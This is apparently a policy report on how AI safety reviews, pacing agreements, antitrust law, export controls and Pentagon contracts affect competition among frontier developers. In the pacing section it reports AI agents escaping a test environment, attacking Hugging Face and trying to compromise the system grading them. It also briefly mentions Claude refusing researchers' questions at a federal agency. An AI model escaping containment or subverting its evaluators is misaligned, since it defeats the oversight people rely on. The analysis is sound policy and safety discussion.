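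AI developers might benefit less than the drug companies did. A patented drug can sell for years after approval, so a company that survives a long review can recover the cost. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than six months old. A two-month review would use up a third of that time, and a year-long review would leave the company with an obsolete product.

The FDA's later history also shows the danger of setting a short deadline. In 1992 Congress let the agency charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for target dates for finishing reviews. Reviews became much faster. But Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems afterwards. A 30-day limit on AI reviews protects developers from endless delay, but could cause the same problem at an understaffed testing centre.

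### What the system has done to competition so far

The clearest costs have fallen on the leaders. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $127 million a day in the second quarter of 2026. If Mythos 5 and Fable 5 would have brought in a tenth of that, withdrawing them for about 19 days cost the company about $240 million, or 2% of the quarter's revenue. The loss could be much higher or lower, because customers may have moved to a competitor or used Anthropic's older models instead. OpenAI delayed another group of products while the administration finished its framework. The leaders were not affected equally, because neither the June export controls nor the request about GPT-5.6 restricted Google.

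Companies trailing the leading developers did better. People familiar with the August framework told Ramkumar that it would probably affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but might not apply to Meta or SpaceX, which had more time to catch up while Anthropic and OpenAI waited. The exemption for open models helped Nvidia, Meta and Chinese developers. The Straits Times called it a setback for Amodei, who wanted compulsory reviews of both open and closed models. If the leading developers' campaign for regulation was really aimed at open models, as Erickson thought, it has failed at this stage.

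The exemption reduces safety, since the best time to catch a dangerous open model is before publication. The government chose instead to protect cheap models and the industry's growth. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous" role and that a regulatory regime would "strangle growth".

A newcomer with a powerful closed model would be in a worse position than either group, because it would not know the threshold and would have no record with the testers. Trevor Horwitz of the security firm TrustNet told TechTarget that large companies could cope with review times more easily than small ones. Lisa Falzone of Athena Security added that business customers might come to treat a federal review as a sign of trust. If hospitals and banks began to expect a review, companies that had passed would gain more from it than they lost in sales while waiting.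 It is too soon to know whether customers will care, and no start-up has publicly said that the review delayed it.

The accord may also help its six signatories, who agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards that might one day become law. Standards based on their existing practices would suit them better than their rivals. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. For now the accord binds nobody outside the group, and an external auditor is a small expense for companies of this size. Joint standards can also restrict competition, which is one reason Amodei wanted an antitrust waiver for safety talks.

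So far, executive discretion has hurt Anthropic and OpenAI and helped the developers closest behind them. Officials could change that without a new law, by extending review to open models or speeding it up for a developer they favour.

### What review times would show

The government could publish the date each developer submitted a model, the date testing ended, and what the testers concluded, while keeping the technical findings secret. This could settle much of the argument over whether its reviews favour some developers. Researchers would also need a rough measure of each model's hacking ability, because a more dangerous model ought to take longer to review.

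| If review times mainly reflect | Researchers should find |
|---|---|
| The danger of the model | Equally capable models take equally long, whoever makes them |
| Experience with the developer | Each company's reviews get shorter as it submits more models |
| Access to officials | Companies with more meetings or better political relations wait less, even with the same testing record |
| A shortage of testers | Everyone waits longer when several models arrive together |

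If Anthropic's reviews took 15 days and a start-up's first review took 30, that would show an advantage for Anthropic but not its cause. If the start-up's second review took 22 days and its third took 16, Carpenter's theory would explain the gap well, and the disadvantage would be temporary. If the start-up's fifth review still took 30 days, while another newcomer with friends in the White House waited 10, Chilson's explanation would look much stronger.

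Incidents after release would also help show whether officials favour familiar companies. If officials approve these companies' models quickly because they know the models are safer, those models should be involved in no more incidents than models approved slowly. More frequent incidents would suggest that the companies had received an easier test.

The FDA studies could use hundreds of drugs, but researchers would have far fewer AI models to compare, which would limit what they could learn. If review times typically varied by about 10 days for reasons unrelated to the developer, researchers would need about 16 models from established companies and 16 from newcomers to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-day difference between the two groups. Three established companies that each submitted four models a year would reach 16 in 16 months, but newcomers might take many years to submit that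 many.

Published times would also leave out companies that gave up before applying and delays that began with a phone call. For example, the White House stopped the expansion of Glasswing before any formal review existed. A useful record would therefore include every official request to delay a model or restrict its customers, with the date, agency and reason. Developers could publish most of these details themselves, as Anthropic did on 12 June when it gave the exact minute the export control letter arrived.

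## Agreements to slow development and the charge of forming a cartel

Government review delays one model at a time, but in his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei called for every leading company to slow its progress at once. Critics such as David Sacks soon accused him of trying to form a cartel, whose members also agree to hold back what they sell.

### What Amodei proposed

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been helping to build the next generation of AI since about the summer, and he feared that progress would outrun developers' ability to understand and control their systems. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and that hundreds of them attacked the platform and tried to compromise the system grading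 them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check how it trains models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
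2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. The government helps where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that each side can verify what the other does.

The second step caused most of the trouble. As Holland & Knight describe it, if a model showed a certain ability, such as breaking into software at a given success rate, its developer might have to stop training or releasing it until it passed agreed safety tests. Companies could also limit the computing power they used, or how far they let AI improve AI.

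Amodei did not want anyone to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models available then. They can learn far more from current models, and he wrote that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. He also wrote that coordinated pacing would provide this time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That was a sensible assurance to give competitors he wanted to recruit, but it also drew critics' attention to whether coordination would protect the companies' commercial advantage.

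### Rivals agreed and governments did not

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, publicly supported Amodei the same day, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Altman also promised to let evaluators into OpenAI.

President Trump refused. Alberto reported him as saying, "Whoever wins AI wins". Trump also called efforts to limit the technology part of a "conspiracy", and asked why the industry's leaders wanted rules that could drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Sacks opposed the plan for nearly the opposite reason. In the post that Townhall quoted, he accused the companies of wanting an exemption from antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel". The two objections are hard to reconcile, because the same rule is unlikely to both ruin the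 leading companies and protect them.

China's state-run *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to hold back Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies". His third step did offer China a part in the plan. But he was asking China to slow its AI development while also wanting to keep American controls on chip exports, which were already meant to slow it.

### Why competitors may not agree to slow down

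The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Two chipmakers, for example, may not agree to postpone faster chips, though either could lawfully postpone its own independently.

American courts judge agreements between competitors in two ways. If the only purpose is to limit competition, as with price-fixing or a joint cut in output, the agreement is illegal whatever the companies' justification. If the restriction is part of a useful joint project, the court weighs the restriction's benefits to competition against its harm. The law firm Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow development as a restriction on output, which would put it in the first group. Companies would face much less legal risk if they paid for safety research together and each set its own timetable.

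The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument for restricting competition in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). Engineers had defended their ban on competitive bidding by saying that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. That reasoning would also count against Amodei, although his case is stronger on the facts because a pacing agreement could be limited to dangerous abilities, while the engineers had banned price competition on every project.

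Carmakers have given judges and regulators good reason to distrust joint slowdowns. In 1969 the Justice Department sued American manufacturers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. In both cases the companies held back technology that would have protected the public. The public might gain from the agreement Amodei wants, because it would slow a technology that endangers people. But a court would still see competitors promising each other not to improve their products too quickly.

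### What an exemption would change

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes Amodei as asking the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for them, or for an antitrust exemption, before starting work. He was right about outside evaluators and incident reports, which a company can adopt on its own. His argument would be weaker if he meant joint limits on training.

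Congress could pass an exemption that protected companies from both government cases and private lawsuits. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could instead publish guidance on which agreements they would not challenge. Guidance is quicker to issue and easier to withdraw, but customers and state governments could still sue. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points to the two agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could exchange technical details of attacks. A similar statement on AI could reassure developers that they can share details of dangerous flaws in models, though it would not necessarily cover agreements about release dates or the pace of development.

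Antitrust officials from both parties doubted that the industry needed an exemption. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any frontier developer that had a concrete concern. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room to cooperate than the debate over an exemption suggests.

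In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, put the question to a panel of antitrust experts, whose answers it published in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that restricted competition. Another cited the engineers' case and feared that if judges weighed safety against competition, they would soon have to weigh every other social goal too. A third wanted neither an exemption nor guidance, and argued that the government should regulate frontier models directly. The Chamber chose the panel and published the answers without names or totals, so the paper is a useful collection of arguments but a poor measure of opinion among antitrust lawyers.

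Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had already introduced a bill on the subject, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, on 23 July. Banks's office presented it as a defence against Chinese espionage (*Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*, 2026). The bill would let developers share information about stolen models, cyberattacks and loss of control, but price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts would remain illegal.

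Companies could also agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first, according to the Office of Senator Adam Schiff's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026). Banks's announcement left out this second power. The attorney general could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption. Google was the only frontier developer among the endorsers Schiff listed.

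That power would apply only to deployment, but Amodei also wants limits on how developers train models and use them internally to build better ones. Companies that agreed to train more slowly might still be breaking the law. The Senate sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th) Congressional Activities*. Josh Hawley, a Republican on the committee, said in September that "there is no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an antitrust exemption.

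The information-sharing part of the bill could help the leading developers more than the power to delay. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could warn each other about accounts copying their models through distillation, a foreign developer blocked by one would find it much harder to start again with another. The public might well benefit too, but the leaders would go longer without cheap competition.

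### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies behind them in a federal court in California. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable. They hope to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

The subscribers accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, is at least as alarmed about AI as Amodei. He told reporters that AI could kill everyone if its safety were governed by private agreements between for-profit companies.

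To win, the subscribers must prove that the companies made an agreement. Their main evidence is that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort. The endorsements and the statement show that the companies' leaders and staff wanted similar things, but neither contains a promise to delay a particular model. Anthropic also released Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay was published.

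The damages could still be large, because American law awards successful antitrust plaintiffs three times their losses. If 10 million subscribers paying $20 a month lost a tenth of that value for six months, their losses would total $120 million and the companies would owe them $360 million. The best argument for giving developers clearer protection is that a company's lawyers might advise it to avoid even harmless meetings about safety while the case continued.

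So far the court has dealt with procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, and the subscribers opposed both moves on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on 16 November, in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, that the judge had refused to let the company separate itself.

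### Who would gain from a slower race

A joint slowdown is structured like a cartel: the companies spend less on competing with each other, and customers wait longer for better products. Whether it is worse for society than an ordinary race depends on how much harm it prevents to people outside the agreement.

Suppose a delay costs customers $2 billion and saves the developers $1 billion. Society loses $1 billion overall, and a net loss is the usual result of a cartel. Now suppose the delay also lowers by one percentage point the chance of an attack that does $300 billion of damage, a figure in the range Amodei fears. That is worth $3 billion to the possible victims, so society gains $2 billion overall. If the reduction were only a tenth of a point, it would be worth $300 million and society would lose $700 million. A judge who followed the engineers' case would leave the victims out of the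 calculation, so Congress is better placed than a court to decide whether a slowdown is worth having.

How much the companies gain depends mostly on who else has to slow down. Suppose the leaders are four months ahead of their rivals, roughly the average gap between closed and open models, and then halve their pace. Rivals who carry on as before gain half a month on them every month, and catch up after eight months.

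4 + t/2 = t, so t = 8

The rivals catch up in eight months. If the leaders slowed by only a quarter, they would stay ahead for 16 months. Eight months may be too short an estimate, because rivals who depend on copying the leaders would probably slow down as they got closer. But leaders who slow down alone eventually lose their lead.

If everyone halves their pace, however, the rivals need eight months instead of four to reach the point where the leaders stand today. The leaders' advantage lasts twice as long, which would suit Anthropic well because it depends heavily on selling new models. A slowdown therefore protects the leaders only if it applies to their rivals too.

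A private agreement cannot bind a company that refuses to join, and Chinese developers would be outside it in any case. This weakens the charge that Amodei wants an antitrust waiver to protect Anthropic from the companies behind it. A law could bind American rivals, and companies would not need a waiver to obey one. Ferguson's remark about "moat-digging" is more precise than Sacks's about a cartel, because Ferguson objected to combining regulation with an antitrust exemption. Regulation could hold back trailing companies while the exemption let the leaders stop competing with each other.

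Musk's support is hard to explain as a bid for protection. xAI trails the leaders, so it would do best to stay outside the agreement and catch up while they slowed down.

The American Conservative gives a different commercial motive. Frontier developers lose money partly because each has to spend heavily to keep up with the others. If they all slowed down, each could spend less without falling behind. In the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic spent $18.8 billion on computing and infrastructure. If half of that went into developing new models, and halving the pace halved the cost, the company would save about $520 million a month, or $4.2 billion over eight months.

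Those savings would not last if outsiders caught up. If the new competition forced Anthropic to cut its prices by a tenth, it would lose $6.8 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of revenue, which would cancel out the $4.2 billion in savings in about seven and a half months. Most of its computing contracts are also fixed, so the company would save money only if it found another use for the capacity. It probably could, since it ran short of capacity in the third quarter.

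The American Conservative compares Amodei's proposal to a plan that Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted during the Great Depression. Swope wanted trade associations to limit competition with the government's support, and his ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration of 1933. His plan applied to companies with at least 50 employees, so it would have covered most sizeable competitors. American laws on frontier AI cover very few companies and do not restrict low-cost followers below the threshold. Amodei's proposal would be much closer to Swope's if its limits applied to developers well behind the leaders.

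### The dispute over evaluators

Any agreement to slow development needs someone to check that the companies comply. Members of a cartel also need to catch cheats. The American Conservative recalls that nineteenth-century railways wanted published rates partly so that no member could secretly undercut the others. Evaluators who described each company's progress in detail could help AI companies enforce a cartel in the same way. They could reduce this risk by reporting only whether a company had kept within its limits and giving the details to the government.

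Sacks objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei named, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". METR's own statements answer part of this charge. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a post appealing for donations, that METR had not accepted payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. METR says it is funded by donations, avoids conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. METR's *Why donate?* describes the organisation's supporters as "a wide range of independent donors".

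| Alleged tie | What the record shows | Do METR's rules forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic pays METR | No payment for evaluations, but developers provide free access to their models | Payment yes, free access no |
| Employees of AI companies give it money | METR was once open to limited gifts from them, and now refuses them | Yes |
| Anthropic's investors give it money | Jaan Tallinn was the source of a 2025 grant | No |
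| It received money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic | The foundation supported METR's parent organisation in 2022 | No |

METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. In the discussion below Barnes's post, METR's position was that it could accept them if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. By August 2026, it refused any donation made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

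METR does have a tie to investors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* records $548,000 from Tallinn's giving in 2025, including $428,000 in matching funds. METR's ban covers the companies' employees but not their shareholders, and Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is not an independent donor when METR is judging Anthropic. He led Anthropic's first big funding round, which makes his grant to METR more awkward. Erickson's column in Townhall wrongly says that another investor, Dustin Moskovitz, led it.

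The link through Karnofsky is older and less direct. In 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which METR was part of until it became a separate organisation at the end of 2023. Karnofsky jointly ran Open Philanthropy at the time and was already connected to Anthropic by marriage. METR has good reason to disclose this history, but it does not show that Anthropic controls METR now.

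These sums are also modest. Karpf notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so Tallinn's grant would cover one such salary for less than a year and a half. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to act as another evaluator. That averages $200 million a year, about 365 times METR's grant from Tallinn, so money is a greater concern in Accenture's case.

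Karpf is more concerned that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's staff and do similar work for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. Barnes also wrote that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff. METR could require evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected, but that would make it even harder to recruit good ones.

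Karpf also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic cannot take away. The agreements Anthropic and OpenAI made in the autumn partly support this, and no law obliges either company to continue them. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff had employee-like access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish. In November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

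METR has already used its freedom to criticise Anthropic. In November it published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and said that Anthropic's own risk report in August had understated the acceleration. An evaluator under Anthropic's control is unlikely to have published that weeks before the company sold its shares. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason might be sincere, but the redactions would also protect Anthropic's lead. A government official with the right to read the full report could judge whether they were necessary.

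## Trade controls, government contracts and public money

Governments also affect competition in AI through measures that do not regulate safety. The United States decides who may buy advanced chips, which developers supply its armed forces and whose construction costs it helps to pay. A leading developer's gains or losses from these decisions could far exceed the cost of an audit.

### How trade controls reach Chinese developers

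Most of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and their low prices limit what Anthropic and OpenAI can charge. American trade controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train new models and run them for customers.

American companies have needed a licence since 2022 to sell China powerful AI chips such as Nvidia's H100. Some Chinese developers got round this by using smuggled chips or Huawei's, and others by renting Nvidia chips over the internet from foreign data centres, which could buy them legally. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets these rentals. Data centres outside the United States now need a licence to provide Chinese companies with the computing power of more than about 750 H100s, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Some operators that already provide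 this much must obtain permission by 17 February 2027, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

The limit is low for a frontier developer. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 750 chips would need about a year to train a model that requires 10^25 operations, and more than ten years for one that requires 10^26. A small Chinese start-up could work within that limit, but a company like Moonshot could not.

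The controls cannot affect a model that its developer has already published, and they may even have encouraged publication. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reported that chip shortages in 2025 hurt Chinese companies most when they tried to run their models for customers. Moonshot's users complained that its Kimi K2 model was slow. By publishing the weights, Moonshot let foreign hosts run the model on chips that Moonshot could not buy. Some of the low-priced competition that American developers now face may therefore be a side effect of the controls.

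American developers also try to stop distillation, mostly by detecting and blocking the accounts involved. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.AI). Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its K3 model. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that blocking distillation would mainly slow updates to existing models, while the limits on computing power would mainly delay the next flagship models, which need huge training runs.

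### How long the delay might be

Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. People familiar with the company told Reuters that it expects to take a year or more between major releases if it loses all its overseas computing. In that case, its next flagship, Kimi K4, might arrive around the middle of 2027.

Suppose each new Chinese model matches the frontier as it stood four months earlier. A Chinese developer that releases a model every six months is between four and ten months behind, or seven on average. If it releases one a year, it is between four and 16 months behind, or ten on average. The extra three months of lead would be valuable to Anthropic, which depends on selling new models.

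That calculation probably overstates the benefit to American developers, because customers can choose among several Chinese suppliers. Zhipu, which has worked with Huawei on alternatives to Nvidia's chips, missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed better safeguards against distillation. But Zhipu released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, the same month and said it matched models three or four times its size. Moonshot has meanwhile begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models, so Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards have partly shifted distillation to other companies' models.

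Huawei is unlikely to fill the whole gap soon. Chris McGuire, a former American official, argued in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* in 2025 that Huawei's best chip was roughly equal to an H100 on paper but worse in practice. He also argued that Huawei's manufacturing technology had stalled. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Chinese chips could sustain long training runs. The forecasts about Moonshot come from unnamed people and assume that it loses all access, but the Commerce Department will decide on licences case by case.

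### What the American companies asked for

In a letter to the White House in March 2025, OpenAI called the Chinese developer DeepSeek state-subsidised and state-controlled, and compared it to Huawei. It proposed that countries with the freest access to American chips should ban Chinese equipment and models that violated privacy or created security risks. A spokesperson later said that OpenAI did not want to stop people from using models like DeepSeek's, but wanted more countries to be able to buy American computing if their data centres did not rely on risky Chinese technology.

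Anthropic concentrated on chips, and the same month it asked the government to restrict the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia sold to China. By 2026 Amodei wanted to ban both the sale of powerful chips to Chinese AI companies and large-scale distillation. In February 2026 he said Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by refusing to serve companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Giving up that revenue is some evidence of sincerity, although cutting off those customers also made it harder to distill Anthropic's models.

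Nvidia wanted the opposite, and for a long time it was more successful. The government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. That December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the government agreed to allow sales of the stronger H200. Under the resulting rule, it would review licence applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. BIS, the Commerce Department's export control bureau, also required independent tests of the chips and checks on remote users, among other conditions. Lau and colleagues reported from licensing records that the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. None had been shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped shipping H200s to China.

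Lau and colleagues also report that Commerce agents investigated Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. After Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, the case went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure, and the sequence of events does not prove that Nvidia influenced the case. But Nvidia clearly did obtain looser rules on the H200, while the developers that supposedly control AI policy wanted stricter ones.

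### The security case and the commercial gain

There are good reasons for controls on chip sales to China even if Anthropic profits from them. The chips that train a chatbot can also train software for hacking or military planning. Lau and colleagues reported that the Commerce Department approved the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent and half as many to Alibaba. The Pentagon now classes both firms as Chinese military companies. Slower progress in China would also give American developers the extra time for safety work that Amodei's pacing plan requires.

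Delaying Chinese developers has both security and commercial benefits, so the companies' arguments for controls do not establish which benefit they value more. The particular measures they support are better evidence. A limit on the largest training runs affects the models most useful to an army. A ban on running a published Chinese model in an American or allied data centre would immediately remove a cheap competitor but do much less for security, because the model does not need to send any data to China. The model could contain hidden flaws, but testers could look for those without banning every Chinese model.

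American start-ups would bear part of the cost. Claude Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a start-up that spent $2 million a year on Kimi would have to spend $4 million to do the same work with Opus. OpenAI's March 2025 proposal was therefore closer to trade protection than Anthropic's request for chip controls, at least in the countries where it would have applied.

### How the government spreads its contracts

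In July 2025 the Defense Department signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes documents showing that the companies agreed to build prototypes for uses from logistics to "warfighting". The equal limits suggest the department was trying not to favour one leading developer over another, but smaller developers received no comparable contract.

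Civilian agencies paid almost nothing for their first chatbots. In August and September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to the government for $1, Google for 47 cents and xAI for 42 cents. These introductory prices were meant to win customers who might pay more later. They saved taxpayers money, but a start-up that needed revenue could not have matched them.

The military used some developers' models more than others, even though their contracts were equal. Claude was one of the few models available on the military's classified networks, largely through Maven, a system made by Palantir. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, later said it had been a mistake to depend on a single model, whichever company made it.

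### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Early in 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon insisted on being able to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". In February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally excluded the company from the department's contracts as a supply chain risk. *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals* (Noury, 2026) says the government had never before given an American firm that label.

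OpenAI announced in March that it would supply classified networks instead. *Google, Nvidia and other tech titans sign AI deal with the Pentagon* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reported that by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies, including Google, SpaceX, Microsoft and Amazon. In September Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved away from Anthropic. He also said that soldiers preferred ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than both, though he was not a neutral judge.

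OpenAI said its agreement also excluded domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. If so, the Pentagon accepted limits from OpenAI that sounded much like those it had refused from Anthropic. The terms may have differed, especially on who decided whether a use was allowed. Personal hostility may also have mattered, since Hegseth called Amodei an "ideological lunatic" in front of Congress.

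Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that he had acted illegally under one of them and had punished the company for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other, a 2018 law on government supply chains, by two votes to one. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the California court held that the first law required a bad motive, while the appeals court decided that the second required only a reasonable fear that Claude might fail in an operation. The appeals court had evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. The dissenting judge thought that both laws required malice.

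The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon stop its contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but it does not ban Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

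The lost $200 million contract was small for Anthropic. It equals slightly more than one day's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate, and government agencies supply less than 1% of the annual total, according to the prospectus quoted in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Hegseth's wider threat was much more dangerous. He had declared that no company doing business with the Pentagon could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Amazon and Google both work for the Pentagon and provide the computing that Anthropic needs to run Claude. If the government had enforced Hegseth's declaration, they might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

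Anthropic warned that US government retaliation could cost it billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*. Its total revenue still rose by about 47% between the second and third quarters, so the government clearly did not severely damage the company, though revenue might have grown faster without the dispute.

OpenAI and xAI gained work that Anthropic lost. There is no good evidence that they arranged this, and technology companies supported Anthropic's lawsuit. The dispute also helped at least one newer developer. Reflection AI, a start-up backed by Nvidia, won a place on the classified networks before it had released a model, according to TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia*. The Pentagon wanted an American alternative to Chinese open models. However, Reflection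 was not a typical small firm, as it was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of $25 billion.

### OpenAI and the federal "backstop"

On 5 November 2025, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said at a business conference that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would help finance AI chips. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she answered, "Exactly." OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion over eight years, so many people took her remarks as a request for taxpayers to cover its losses.

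Friar retracted the word within hours. She wrote that it had "muddied the point", which was that both companies and the government had to help build American industry (ITPro). David Sacks ruled out a federal bailout and said that if one of America's leading developers failed, others would replace it. Altman wrote the next day that OpenAI did not "have or want" guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. He added that if OpenAI made mistakes it could not fix, "we should fail" (techpartner.news, *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*).

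Altman's explanation fits OpenAI's most recent request to the government. Nine days before Friar spoke, Lehane (2025) asked the White House for grants, loans or loan guarantees for manufacturers, including makers of electrical equipment. The explanation fits less well with an earlier request that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) found. In its March 2025 letter, OpenAI asked for "[t]ax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure, which would include OpenAI and its partners. Warren noted that Altman had rejected guarantees for OpenAI but not for the industry.

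Lehane also wanted to extend a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and data centres. Altman called this "super different than loan guarantees to OpenAI", as Business Day (2025) reported. It is different, because a tax credit does not leave the government with a failed company's debts. But OpenAI and its partners planned to invest more than $400 billion in data centres over three years, so the credit could still be worth more than $140 billion if all of that spending qualified. Competitors could claim it too, but in proportion to what they built, and a start-up that rented its computing would benefit only if its supplier cut prices.

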